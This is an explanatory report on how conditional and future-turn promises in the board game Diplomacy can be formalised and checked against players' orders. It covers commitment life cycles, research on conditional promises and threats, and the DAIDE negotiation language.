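# Conditional and future-turn promises in Diplomacy: how to write them down and when they are broken

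## How do Diplomacy's turns and orders work, and why are some promises hard to check?

Diplomacy is a board game of negotiation and war for seven players. Each player directs one of the powers of Europe on the eve of the First World War: England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria-Hungary (usually just Austria), Russia or Turkey. Allan B. Calhamer designed the game, which *DipGame* (Fabregues and Sierra, 2011) dates to 1954. The players draw lots for their powers, and after that chance plays no part. They talk, mostly in private, but the rules don't oblige them to do what they say they will. They then write orders for their armies and fleets in secret, and all the orders take effect together.

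An online game of Diplomacy can leave a record of both messages and orders, which is useful for studying cooperation and deception. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015) used the game because its orders are machine readable, so supports and attacks show who is working with whom and who is working against whom. Some promises, but not all, can be checked in a similar way, by comparing them with the player's next orders.

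Some promises can be checked against the next set of orders. Others depend on what another player does or on how the board looks, or they fall due a season or more later, so the next orders may not show whether they were kept. A player can seem treacherous while keeping a bargain exactly. Understanding how that happens requires knowing the game's calendar and a few of its combat rules.

### The board and the calendar

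The map has 75 provinces, land and sea, and 34 of them contain a supply centre. Each power keeps one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre it controls, and a player who reaches 18 centres wins. All units are equally strong and a province has room for only one, so a lone unit cannot push another out. Players therefore need help from their rivals, and according to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), the game is designed so that no one can win without it.

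A year has a spring turn and a fall turn. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the sixth edition of the official rules, divides each turn into phases such as talking, writing orders and resolving them. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) counts only the steps at which players may have orders to give, which makes five phases a year: spring movement, spring retreat, fall movement, fall retreat and winter adjustment. This report uses "phase" in the second sense because it is more convenient for dating promises. Each phase has a short code. F1902M is the movement phase of fall 1902, F1902R is the retreat phase that follows, W1902A is the winter adjustment after that, and S1903M is the movement phase of spring 1903.

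Most of the action happens in the movement phases. If an attack dislodges a unit (forces it out of its province), the owner uses the retreat phase to move it to a free neighbouring province or disband it. In the winter adjustment, each power builds or removes units until it has as many units as centres, though it may decline a build. Centres change hands only after a fall turn. In the official rulebook's sample game, a French army enters Spain in spring 1901 and moves on to Portugal in the fall, so France gets a new unit for Portugal but none for Spain.

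Under the official rules, players negotiate before each movement phase, and after the first turn each negotiation lasts 15 minutes. They may not talk before retreats or adjustments. Games by mail or online run more slowly. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) gives 24 to 72 hours for a round. So after a player makes a promise in the fall about the following spring, there are two phases without negotiation, in which units may retreat, be removed or be built, and then the players negotiate again before the promise can be kept.

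### Free talk and secret orders

During negotiation, players may say anything to anyone. They may also put agreements in writing, but under the rulebook these "do not bind a player to anything he or she may say". In one of the rulebook's examples, Russia lies to Germany, saying that its army will leave Prussia. Germany orders its army in Berlin to Prussia and its fleet in Kiel to Berlin. The Russian army holds instead, so the German army cannot leave Berlin and the fleet cannot enter it.

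In a movement phase, a unit can hold, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit, or (if it is a fleet at sea) convoy an army across water. A unit without an order holds. Players can't see each other's orders until everyone has finished writing. The board position and the orders then fully determine the outcome.

### Support, cuts, void supports and bounces

A unit has a strength of one, plus one for each valid support, whether it moves or stays where it is. An attacker can enter a defended province only if it is stronger than the defender. If two forces of equal strength try to enter the same province, neither gets in, and players say the moves "bounce".

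Support can come from any power's unit, with or without the consent of the power it helps. The supporting unit gives up its own move, and it must be able to reach the province where its support applies. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* gives an example. France moves an army from Paris to Burgundy while Germany moves one there from Munich, and both bounce. A French army in Marseilles could get the army from Paris into Burgundy by supporting its move. But if Italy moves from Piedmont to Marseilles, it cuts that support, and the two armies bounce as before. An attack on a supporting unit cuts its support even when the attack fails.

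As an exception, an attack from the province into which the support is going does not cut the support unless it dislodges the supporting unit. The running example below depends on this rule. Without it, a defender could break up almost any supported attack by attacking one of the supporting units.

Support for a move also fails if it names a different move from the one the other unit was ordered to make. In the rulebook's illustration, an army in Bohemia supports an army in Munich to Silesia, but the army in Munich goes to Tyrolia, so the support has no effect. It does not count as support for holding in Munich either. DPjudge, a program that adjudicates Diplomacy games, marks such a support "void". Its published algorithm first removes the void supports and then the cut ones, works out which moves bounce, and rechecks the supports in case a successful attack has dislodged a supporting unit.

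Experienced players check who could cut a support. The *Library of Diplomacy Tactics* discusses an Italian attack on Trieste with one support from Tyrolia and another from the Adriatic Sea. The first is reliable, because the Austrian army in Vienna cannot attack Tyrolia and help defend Trieste in the same phase. The second is vulnerable to a fleet in Albania, which cuts it in the example. A sincere offer of support can therefore be worth little if a third power has a unit adjacent to the supporting one.

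### What a player ordered and what came of it

For each unit in each phase, the submitted order needs to be kept separate from the adjudicated result. The order is what a power told the unit to do, and the result is what happened when all the orders were resolved together. A player controls the order but only influences the result. As Fabregues and Sierra point out, a player cannot be sure how a move will turn out, since it may conflict with moves that others are making at the same time.

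Game software keeps both orders and their results. Paquette and colleagues' open-source engine, diplomacy (2019), marks a successful order with a blank label and other orders with labels such as "bounce", "void", "cut" and "dislodged". It stores these labels by phase and unit, and its documentation shows that one unit can have several at once.

Even a submitted order doesn't always show what the player meant. Units hold by default, so a hold may result from a decision, a missed deadline or an unusable order. This matters more when language models play. Duffy, Paech and colleagues tested general-purpose models on the same engine, which rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of their orders as invalid (*Democratizing Diplomacy*, 2025). When a model did not answer in time or gave a faulty order, the researchers' software asked again and, if that failed too, entered a hold. A checker that sees only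 the final list of orders would mistake that hold for a choice.

### The running example: a bargain over Munich

In this invented position for F1902M, Italy has armies in Bohemia and Tyrolia, Austria has one in Silesia, Germany has armies in Munich and Berlin, and Russia has one in Warsaw. Bohemia, Tyrolia, Silesia and Berlin all border Munich, and Warsaw borders Silesia. The other units don't affect the example.

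Italy wants the supply centre of Munich and writes to Austria, "If you support me into Munich, I'll leave Tyrolia next spring." Austria has good reason to listen because Tyrolia borders Vienna and Trieste, two of Austria's three starting centres, and an Italian army there threatens both.

Italy then orders its army in Bohemia into Munich, with support from Tyrolia. Germany holds in Munich with support from Berlin, so the attack is two against two and bounces. Austria's support from Silesia would make it three against two and put Italy in Munich. Italy's own support is secure because the only German army that can reach Tyrolia is the one in Munich, the province under attack, and it cannot dislodge the army in Tyrolia. But Russia can cut Austria's support by moving from Warsaw to Silesia, which would make the attack two against two again.

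Small changes in the orders produce quite different combinations of Austrian conduct and Italian success:

| Orders in F1902M | Austria's army in Silesia | Attack against defence at Munich | Does Italy enter Munich? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above, Russia stays in Warsaw | Orders the support; it counts | 3 against 2 | Yes |
| Russia moves to Silesia | Orders the support; cut | 2 against 2 | No |
| Austria declines to help | Holds | 2 against 2 | No |
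| Italy attacks from Tyrolia, with support from Bohemia | Supports a move from Bohemia; void | 2 against 2 | No |
| Austria declines, and Berlin does not support Munich | Holds | 2 against 1 | Yes |
| Germany moves from Munich to Silesia, with support from Berlin | Orders the support; cut, and the army dislodged | Munich is empty | Yes |

The three failures leave identical maps, with every army where it started. Yet in one case Austria did as Italy asked, in another it refused, and in the third it sent a support that did not match because Italy attacked with the other army. The two unusual successes are just as hard to interpret. In one, Italy takes Munich without Austria's help. In the other, Austria orders the support, Germany drives the Austrian army out of Silesia, and Italy moves into Munich, which the German army has just left.

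### From an easy promise to a hard one

Suppose that Italy had told Austria only, "I will hold in Tyrolia this turn." One line of the record settles it, namely the order that Italy submitted for that army in F1902M. If Italy ordered a hold, it kept its word, whatever Germany and Russia were doing, and it would have kept its word even if someone had dislodged the army. If Italy ordered a move, it broke its word, even if the move bounced and the army never left. (One could quibble over a support order, which also keeps the army in place, but the same line of the record decides the matter once the quibble is out of the way.)

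That check fails for the bargain over Munich. In F1902M the army in Tyrolia supports the attack and stays put. Italy never said it would leave in the fall, and the plan needed the army there. But a checker that looks for "leave Tyrolia" in the next set of orders finds no departure and reports a broken promise, and a betrayal rate built on such reports would include it as a lie. Checking S1903M instead fixes this error, but if Austria had declined to help in the fall, the checker would still wrongly report a broken promise when Italy stayed through the spring, because Italy would have no obligation under the bargain to leave.

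Italy, which makes the promise, is the promisor, and Austria, which receives it, is the promisee. The "if" part of a promise is the antecedent, and the "then" part is the consequent. "I will hold in Tyrolia this turn" has no antecedent, and its consequent is a single order by the promisor in the current phase. The bargain over Munich differs from this promise in several ways.

This promise depends on an act of the promisee, so someone has to read Austria's orders before judging whether Italy kept its word. The condition itself is also unclear. "Support me into Munich" could mean that Austria submits the right order, that the support counts, or that Italy ends up in Munich. All three happen in the first row of the table. In the second row, Austria submits the right order, but the support doesn't count and Italy doesn't end up in Munich.

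The consequent also has a later date. By S1903M the record contains a retreat phase, an adjustment phase and another round of talk. Italy may by then have removed the army in Tyrolia for its own reasons, or agreed with Austria on something else. The delay also shifts risk to Austria, which performs first. If the attack succeeds, Italy gains a supply centre that fall, and by spring Austria's goodwill is about all it can still gain from this bargain by leaving Tyrolia. The date needs its own place in any written form of the deal, which even purpose-built notations do not always offer at first. The negotiation language of Fabregues and Sierra adds time only at the sixth of its eight levels.

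Russia promised nothing and may not know about the deal, but one Russian order decides whether Austria's support counts. Neither party to the deal controls that order. Because players negotiate in private, the orders alone do not show why Russia attacked. It may have wanted Silesia, or Germany may have asked for help. Italy itself may have suggested the attack, though that would have hurt its own attempt to take Munich.

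Finally, Italy does not say in its message which of its two armies will attack, and the support is void if Austria guesses wrong. Italy also does not say where the army in Tyrolia will go. A move to Venice in the spring would give Austria what it bargained for, but a move to Trieste would also keep Italy's promise to leave Tyrolia, while putting an Italian army in one of Austria's home centres.

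## What does a conditional promise commit the speaker to?

Before anyone can check Italy's promise to leave Tyrolia, someone has to write down who owes what to whom, and on what condition. Computer scientists who design systems of interacting programs have a standard record for this. It goes back to the work of Munindar Singh. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, proposed a formal account of social commitments and identified the main operations on them. The usual form now has four parts, as in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*:

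C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. The debtor is the promisor and the creditor is the promisee, so the bargain over Munich becomes:

C(Italy, Austria, Austria supports Italy's attack on Munich in F1902M, Italy's army leaves Tyrolia in S1903M)

For now, "supports" means that Austria submits the matching order, even if Russia then cuts the support. An unconditional promise fits the same form. *Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (2013) puts a 1 in place of the condition to show that it is always met. "I will hold in Tyrolia this turn" would be written this way.

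The record of Italy's commitment should not include Italy's intentions. *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* treats commitments as part of the social state that agents share, and goals as part of each agent's private state. The commitment therefore exists even if Italy never meant to leave Tyrolia. This is convenient for anyone working from game records, which contain messages and orders but not the players' thoughts.

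### The life of a promise

In *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, a new commitment starts as "conditional" and becomes "detached" once its antecedent holds. Plainer names for these states are pending and in force, although the paper's diagram uses "pending" for a commitment that someone has suspended. If the antecedent fails, the commitment expires, or lapses.

In an example from *Tosca* (2017), a merchant's quote creates a commitment to ship some goods. The customer then has ten units of time to pay, and the merchant has five units after the payment to ship. If the customer doesn't pay in time, the commitment expires and the merchant isn't at fault for not shipping. If the customer pays in time and the merchant doesn't ship in time, the merchant has violated the commitment.

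The promise over Munich can go through the same states:

| State | What brings it about | What Italy owes |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Italy sends its message before F1902M | Nothing yet |
| In force | Austria orders the support in F1902M | To leave Tyrolia in S1903M |
| Satisfied | After the support, Italy leaves in S1903M | Nothing more |
| Violated | After the support, Italy stays in S1903M | Italy is in breach |
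| Expired | Austria gives its army some other order in F1902M | Nothing |
| Released | Austria tells Italy that it need not leave | Nothing |
| Cancelled | Italy withdraws the promise before Austria acts on it | Nothing |

The promisor can end a conditional promise by cancelling it, and the promisee can end it by releasing the promisor. Cancelling is harmless only while the promise is pending. Once the antecedent has come true, cancellation counts as a violation in the life cycle, so Italy breaks its promise if it writes "the deal's off" after Austria has given its support. Even an earlier cancellation may come too late, because Austria may have already submitted its orders and not read its messages again before the deadline. It would be unfair to let Italy keep the benefit of the support and rely on a notice that Austria never saw.

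Only Austria, or someone whom Austria has authorised, can release Italy. If Germany tells Italy that Austria no longer minds about Tyrolia, that is at best evidence of a release, and Italy should ask Austria. Language models often get this wrong. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in a simulated office chat. Each model promised one colleague to do something once a condition held, and then someone tried to cancel the promise. With no rule about who could cancel, two of the larger models dropped the promise in 89 and 83 per cent of runs when an unauthorised colleague told them to. A smaller model carried out the action in 69 per cent of runs even after the colleague it had made the promise to had cancelled it. A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel largely fixed the larger models' errors, but the smaller models still carried out promises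 after being released from them. Although the study used an office setting, a model playing Italy in Diplomacy has to keep track of the same facts.

There may also be too little evidence to choose a state. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines nine commitment states and requires verification before marking a commitment as discharged or violated. Insufficient evidence of performance is not a violation, so if a game file lacks the orders for S1903M, Italy's promise should stay undecided.

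### When the condition fails

Suppose that Austria's army holds in Silesia and Italy stays in Tyrolia. Did Italy keep its promise?

Austria gave no support, so under the life cycle Italy's promise lapsed. Italy neither kept it nor broke it, just as nobody wins or loses a bet on a cancelled horse race. If the promise were a material conditional, the "if p, then q" of elementary logic, Italy would have kept its word. A material conditional is false only when p is true and q is false, and here p is false because Austria gave no support.

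| Austria supports | Italy leaves | Material conditional | Conditional commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True: kept | Kept |
| Yes | No | False: broken | Broken |
| No | Yes | True: kept | Neither |
| No | No | True: kept | Neither |

Philosophers have long discussed the same choice for assertions. W. V. Quine remarked in 1950 (quoted in *Conditional Assertion in Commitment Space Semantics*) that people usually take "if p, then q" less as affirming a conditional than as conditionally affirming q. Nuel Belnap later formalized the idea in a theory where a speaker who asserts q on the condition p has asserted q if p is true, and nothing if p is false. More recently, Krifka argued in *Indicative and Subjunctive Conditionals in Commitment Spaces* for treating conditional sentences in general as conditional speech acts, partly on the grounds that this explains why "if" sentences do not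 fit freely inside longer sentences.

Michael Dummett, in his essay "Truth" (1959), agreed that there are two kinds of bet. If the condition fails, a conditional bet is off, but someone who bet on the truth of the material conditional wins. He did not think that conditional commands work like conditional bets. When a mother tells her child to wear a coat if he goes out, and he can't find the coat, he may stay at home in order to obey her, so it would be wrong to say that it is as if she had given no command.

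The same can happen with promises if the promisor controls the condition. Suppose Italy tells Austria, "If I attack Munich, I'll do it without the army in Tyrolia", then finds that it needs that army and gives up the attack. Italy has restrained itself because of what it said, and calling the promise "neither kept nor broken" gives Italy no credit for that. In the original bargain, however, Austria controls the condition. When Austria refuses its support, Italy has done nothing that deserves to count as keeping a promise, so the comparison with a bet fits well.

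The choice makes a large difference to statistics. In an invented example of 100 conditional promises, the condition comes true for 40, and the promisors perform 30 of those but not the other 10. The condition fails for the remaining 60, but the promisors do what they offered in 6 of them anyway.

| Way of counting | Kept | Broken | Left out | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
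| Conditional commitment | 30 | 10 | 60 | 75% |
| Consequent only, ignoring the condition | 36 | 64 | 0 | 36% |

The first two rows have the same ten breaches, which are a tenth of all the promises but a quarter of those that came into force. The last row comes from a checker that tests only whether the promisor did what they promised, so it adds 54 breaches by players who owed nothing.

Counting by the material conditional also lets players improve their record with empty promises. A player could make twenty promises like "I will give Austria all my centres if Turkey takes London by next spring" and end with an almost perfect record because the conditions are so unlikely to be met. The 75 per cent is a better measure of whether players keep their word when it binds them. It should still be reported with the other numbers, because a player with only 2 promises in force out of 100 has hardly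 been tested.

### Does "if" mean "only if"?

People often read more into a conditional promise than its literal meaning. The linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky pointed out in 1971 that "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" invites the hearer to conclude that there will be no money without mowing. Linguists call this conditional perfection, because the hearer "perfects" "if" into "if and only if". Similarly, Austria would probably take Italy's message to mean that the army will stay in Tyrolia unless Austria helps.

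Some linguists think this claims too much. In slides reviewing the debate, Zevakhina describes a weaker inference, that the speaker won't hand over the money unconditionally. In the Munich example, Austria can conclude that Italy won't leave Tyrolia unconditionally, but not that support into Munich is the only thing Italy would accept in return.

According to one explanation, the inference depends on the question the speaker is answering. *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection*, by Fabrizio Cariani and Lance Rips, describes experiments that test this. If Austria had asked "What would get you out of Tyrolia?", Italy's sentence would sound like a complete answer, and anything it left out would seem not to count. If Austria had asked "Why should I support you?", Austria would have less reason to expect a full list. Boukendour (2025), in *Discourse conditions for conditional perfection*,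 says that experiments which vary the question have given inconsistent results. She argues that the type of speech act matters too, because people who make a promise control the reward, and their hearers expect them to name all the conditions for it. She told fourteen English speakers that Al had asked Bo "Why would I make you coffee?", that Bo had promised a cookie in return, and that Al had then made no coffee. Eleven concluded that Al got no cookie, and three said they didn't know. This is a very small test, but it suggests that hearers can infer "only if" from a promise even when the question doesn't lead them to.

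Boukendour also expects a weaker effect when nobody controls the condition, as in "If it rains, I'll pick you up from the train station." The speaker is offering help rather than trying to get the hearer to do something. Many offers in Diplomacy are like this. When Italy tells Austria, "If Russia attacks Silesia, I'll support you there", Austria has little reason to conclude that Italy would refuse support in every other case.

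Larger experiments confirm that people take a conditional promise to imply its negative, but not its reversal. Beller (2002), in *Conditional Promises and Threats*, gave 40 students in Freiburg short stories about bargains between children. In one, Henry promises to help Bob with his homework if Bob lends him his bike. Asked what followed from such promises and threats, 85 per cent chose the negative, which in this case is that Henry will not help unless Bob lends the bike. Only 12.5 per cent chose the reversal, "If you help me with my homework, then I will lend you my bike." All the students agreed that the person who is asked for something acts first. *Understanding conditional promises and threats*, by Beller, Andrea Bender and Gregory Kuhnmünch, later reported two more experiments in which people again inferred the negatives but not the reversals.

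Beller then asked what the speaker must do and may do if the other child had not cooperated. In 77.5 per cent of answers the speaker had no obligation to cooperate, and in 10 per cent he had one. In half of the answers he was still permitted to cooperate, in 22.5 per cent he was not, and the rest were undecided. The figures combine promises with threats and come from one small group of students. Still, if people thought that "only if" was part of the speaker's commitment, many more of them should have answered that he was not permitted to cooperate.

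Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one item, Mary said that Paul would get 50 euros if he mowed the lawn, and the lawn was not mowed. Participants were asked whether Paul got the money. In such cases, people took "if" to mean "only if" and answered no more than 88 per cent of the time on average. They didn't treat every "if" this way. When Mary said, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", and John wasn't hungry, people answered 57 per cent of the time that the pizza was there anyway.

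The same researchers tested 25 language models in October and November 2025. They describe twelve, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, as following the truth table of the material conditional, and eight, including Llama 3.3 70B, as treating every "if" as "if and only if". It is hard to say how serious a failing this is, partly because the researchers coded people's answers as true, false or undetermined but models' answers only as true or false, although "it doesn't follow" would be a sensible reply to the question about Paul. Newer models may also behave differently. But the split matters to anyone who uses a model to judge promises, because two models could give different answers about whether Italy's message said it would stay.

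### If Italy leaves Tyrolia anyway

Suppose that Austria refuses its support and Italy moves from Tyrolia to Venice in S1903M anyway. Italy has not broken its promise, because it only said what it would do if Austria helped. *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (2011) points out that a conditional commitment sets no order in time, so the consequent can come about even if the antecedent doesn't hold. A promisor may therefore perform early, while the condition is still open. In this case the condition had already failed in the fall, so the promise had lapsed and the move to Venice was voluntary. A checker that treated "if" as "if and only if" would count the move as a breach. In the invented set of 100 promises, this would raise the number of breaches from 10 to 16 by adding six cases in which the player did more than the promise required.

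Austria may have a different complaint if Italy had planned to go to Venice all along, perhaps because France was threatening it. In that case, Italy asked for Austria's support in return for a move it would have made anyway. Beller notes that a reward which would come anyway cannot motivate the other side. Had Austria given the support, Italy would have kept its promise but still misled Austria about whether the support affected the move. The orders alone can't show that Italy had planned the move all along, since it may equally well have changed its plans over the winter.

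To make the "only if" half binding, one would need a second record:

C(Italy, Austria, Austria gives no support in F1902M, Italy's army stays in Tyrolia in S1903M)

But Austria wants the army gone and would never hold Italy to such a promise. The second record is really a threat.

### Threats, predictions and offers

If Italy writes, "If you don't support me into Munich, I'll take Trieste", the grammar is the same as before, and a careless encoder would list an attack on Trieste as something that Italy owes Austria. Italy would then be in breach for sparing Trieste. Beller's students saw the matter differently. Asked how a speaker could fail to keep to a threat after the other child had complied, 95 per cent said that he would do so by punishing the child anyway. The useful record therefore turns the threat around:

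C(Italy, Austria, Austria supports Italy's attack on Munich in F1902M, Italy does not attack Trieste in S1903M)

If Austria refuses and Italy does nothing, the threat was a bluff. Italy may find it harder to frighten Austria next time, but it hasn't broken its word.

Other studies also find that people take threats as less binding than promises. *Compelling Promises and Hollow Threats* (Verbrugge, Dieussaert and colleagues, 2005) cites a study by Elisabeth Ohm and Valerie Thompson, in which participants judged that the speaker was obliged to do what he had announced in 90 per cent of responses on promises, but 37 per cent on threats. Verbrugge and colleagues see a conflict with Beller, who found obligations in both cases. The two results are compatible, because Ohm and Thompson asked about a duty to carry out the threat, while Beller asked about a duty to refrain from it once the other person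 had complied.

In their own experiment, 39 secondary-school students rated on a seven-point scale how likely a speaker was to make each of several promises and threats, and how likely he was to carry it out. The gap between the two ratings averaged 0.34 points for promises and 0.84 for threats. Almost all of the difference between promises and threats came from extravagant statements, where the gaps were 0.52 and 1.40. For believable statements, the gaps were small and did not differ significantly between promises and threats. The students rated what speakers would probably do, so the results support the idea of a weaker duty only indirectly.

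Van Rooij and Franke (2010) observe in *Promises and Threats with Conditionals and Disjunctions* that "if you do this, I'll do that" can be a promise or a threat, but "you do this, or I'll do that" can only be a threat. "Support me into Munich or I'll take Trieste" is therefore a threat, while an "if" sentence can only be classified by considering the hearer's interests.

A speaker who makes a prediction doesn't undertake to make it come true. If Austria tells Italy, "Russia will stay out of Silesia this fall", and Russia attacks, Austria was wrong but has broken no promise, even if it said "I promise". Kanngiesser (2017) contrasts "I promise I will play with you" with "I promise it will rain", and cites research in which children began to tell promises from predictions only in their teens. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) mentions the related rule that one agent cannot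 directly commit another. Austria can still promise to ask Russia to stay away, and the messages would show whether it did. Advice such as "If you attack Munich now, Germany will collapse" also leaves Austria with no duty if Italy attacks and Germany survives.

An offer may need an answer before it binds anyone. *Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* sorts offers by what counts as acceptance. When the promisor wants an act in return, the other party accepts by performing it. The Munich message is an offer of this kind, so Austria can accept by ordering the support, without replying. When the promisor wants a promise in return, the other party accepts by making that promise. The two promises may then depend on each other, which raises the problem of mutual conditions. If Italy had written, "Promise me your support and I'll promise to leave Tyrolia," there would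 be no deal until Austria promised its support.

The acceptance also has to match the offer. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, a request becomes binding only when the other party accepts the same version of it. If Austria answers, "Yes, provided that you go to Venice", it has made a counter-offer, and Italy has not yet promised to go there. Delivery may matter too. In the experiments of *Moral Intuitions of Promise Keeping*, which used a game about dividing money, people felt less strongly bound by a promise the promisee had not received.

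Even with definitions, sorting messages into these classes is difficult. Tang and colleagues exclude statements of ability ("I can set reminders") and suggestions, and they count offers such as "want me to draft it?" separately. They compared their automatic detector with an existing collection of dialogues in which annotators had marked "commissive" remarks, those that commit the speaker to something. In a sample of 300, the detector found only a fifth of the marked remarks, and a third of the remarks it picked out were unmarked. They had expected low agreement because the older label also covers accepting or declining offers, as well as actions within the conversation. Two studies of the same Diplomacy messages could likewise disagree about how many promises the players made, even before comparing the messages with the players' orders.

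## How have Diplomacy programs written conditions and dates?

The four-part record of a commitment suits someone studying a game from outside, but programs that play Diplomacy need messages they can exchange and read without understanding English. David Norman designed the best-known language of this kind for the Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE), a hobby project that started in 2002. Norman explained in *The Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE) Project* that the aim was to let programs play each other, or humans, without an extra person to look after them. He based the language on one from Daniel Loeb's Diplomacy Programming Project of the 1990s.

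A DAIDE message consists of brackets and three-letter tokens, such as AUS for Austria, AMY for an army and SIL for Silesia. Version 0.178 of the *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* arranges the language in levels. Each level includes everything below it, and a game can restrict its players to the simpler ones.

| Level | What it adds | Main tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Orders and results, without negotiation | SUB, ORD |
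| 10 | Proposals and replies, peace, alliances | PRP, YES, REJ, PCE, ALY |
| 20 | Particular orders, demilitarised zones | XDO, DMZ |
| 30 | Several arrangements in one proposal | AND, ORR |
| 40 | Sharing out supply centres and provinces | SCD, OCC |
| 50 | Combinations inside combinations | CHO |
| 60 | Questions and demands | QRY, INS |
| 70 | Requests for suggestions | WHT, HOW |
| 80 | Accusations | EXP, SRY |
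| 90 | Dates | FOR |
| 100 | Conditions | IFF, THN, ELS |
| 110 | Debts, control of another power's units | XOY, YDO |
| 120 | Passing on messages | SND, FWD |
| 130 | Explanations | WHY, POB |

A last level, numbered 8000, allows ordinary text, which a program would first have to translate into something like these tokens.

### Proposals, replies and withdrawals

PRP proposes an arrangement. Suppose that Italy sends Austria this message:

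```
PRP (XDO ((AUS AMY SIL) SUP (ITA AMY BOH) MTO MUN))
```

Italy proposes that the Austrian army in Silesia support the Italian army's move from Bohemia to Munich. XDO refers to the submitted order, not to its result.

An arrangement is agreed once every power that received the proposal has replied YES to the sender and the other recipients. The reply has to repeat the whole message, so it is clear what the player is accepting. REJ rejects the proposal, and BWX means "none of your business".

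The sender can withdraw a proposal with CCL until the agreement is complete. After that CCL has no effect, but the parties can cancel the agreement with NAR, which means that there is no arrangement on some matter. If Italy proposes NAR for an earlier promise and Austria says YES, Austria has released Italy. NAR (XDO ...) leaves the unit's owner free to give the order or not, whereas NOT (XDO ...) is an agreement that nobody will give it. A player can also override an agreement alone by sending FCT, the token for a statement of fact. This gives the other side notice, but it is still a breach if the promise was already in force.

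AND and ORR join arrangements into a package, which the other side accepts or rejects as a whole. AND suits mutual support. ORR is an inclusive "or", so doing more than one of the listed things is not a breach, and the players may need further messages to agree on which will happen.

### How long an agreement lasts

An XDO arrangement covers the next phase in which that type of order is valid, which for a move or a support is the next movement phase. If Austria proposes XDO ((ITA AMY TYR) MTO VEN) before the fall 1902 orders, it is asking Italy to move from Tyrolia to Venice in F1902M. DAIDE also allows players to talk in retreat and winter phases unless the game's settings forbid it, and the same tokens sent that winter would refer to S1903M. So a checker needs the time the message was sent to date the promise.

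Peace (PCE), alliances (ALY) and demilitarised zones (DMZ) continue until something ends them. Under a DMZ, the named powers must remove their units from the listed provinces and must not move, support, convoy, retreat or build any unit into them. SCD and OCC, which assign centres and provinces, are long-term plans that need not be carried out in the current phase.

A player may accept a proposal late, especially if the turn ends before they reply. The agreement still dates from the proposal, so if Italy proposes the Munich support before F1902M and Austria says YES in the winter, their agreement would cover orders already given. DAIDE therefore advises players not to agree to anything wholly in the past or that someone has already breached. If Italy proposed peace in the fall and then attacked Austria, the peace would already be breached when Austria accepted it in the winter.

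When two agreements conflict, the later one takes precedence. Every power can tell which is later, because the server guarantees that they all receive the same sequence of messages.

FOR replaces the default dates with a phase or a period. Its position relative to NOT matters. Suppose that Austria wants the Italian army in Venice to stay out of Tyrolia in 1903:

```
FOR ((SPR 1903) (FAL 1903)) (NOT (XDO ((ITA AMY VEN) MTO TYR)))
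NOT (FOR ((SPR 1903) (FAL 1903)) (XDO ((ITA AMY VEN) MTO TYR)))
```

The upper line rules out the move in every phase of the period. The lower line only requires at least one phase in which Italy doesn't order it, so Italy could make the move in the spring and still keep its promise by ordering something else in the fall. Read literally, the lower line may not restrict Italy at all, because the period includes the spring retreat phase, when no one can order a move.

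### The Munich bargain in tokens

With FOR and the tokens of level 100, Italy can send Austria its offer about Tyrolia:

```
IFF (XDO ((AUS AMY SIL) SUP (ITA AMY BOH) MTO MUN))
THN (PRP (FOR (SPR 1903) (DMZ (ITA) (TYR))))
```

| Tokens | Reading |
|---|---|
| IFF ( ... ) | If this condition is met: |
| XDO ( ... ) | the following order is given, |
| (AUS AMY SIL) | by the Austrian army in Silesia, |
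| SUP (ITA AMY BOH) MTO MUN | to support the Italian army in Bohemia in its move to Munich, |
| THN ( ... ) | then this message applies: |
| PRP ( ... ) | I propose that, |
| FOR (SPR 1903) | in the movement phase of spring 1903, |
| DMZ (ITA) (TYR) | Italy clear its units out of Tyrolia and send none in |

In DAIDE, IFF means "if", not "if and only if" as it does in logic. An optional part starting with ELS covers what happens otherwise, and Italy has left it out.

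The tokens specify two things that Italy's English message did not. They name Bohemia as the starting point of the attack, so Austria knows which army to support, and they make Austria's submitted order the condition. The date of the condition still depends on the default. To be safe, Italy could state the date by writing IFF (FOR (FAL 1902) (XDO ...)), since a condition takes the same form as an arrangement.

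FOR sets when the demilitarised zone starts as well as when it ends. Without it, the zone would begin at once, and Italy would have to withdraw the army in Tyrolia that supports its attack. The zone lasts for one phase, so Italy could order an army back into Tyrolia in F1903M, which Austria may not have expected. DMZ also forbids Italy to support any other unit into Tyrolia that spring, a restriction Italy never offered in English.

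The message still leaves Italy free to go to Trieste. Austria could ask for a narrower consequent:

```
FOR (SPR 1903) (ORR (XDO ((ITA AMY TYR) MTO VEN))
                    (XDO ((ITA AMY TYR) MTO PIE)))
```

This limits the army to Venice or Piedmont. It also makes the promise easier to check, because XDO covers only the order. With DMZ, players could argue about whether Italy had "removed" an army that tried to leave and bounced.

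More basically, in tokens PRP turns Italy's statement of what it would do into a proposal, which needs a YES from Austria. DAIDE doesn't treat conduct as acceptance, so if Austria supported the attack without replying, there would be no agreement. Austria can send YES with the whole IFF message inside it before the fall orders, or wait until the condition has come true. Waiting does no harm here because FOR has fixed the date.

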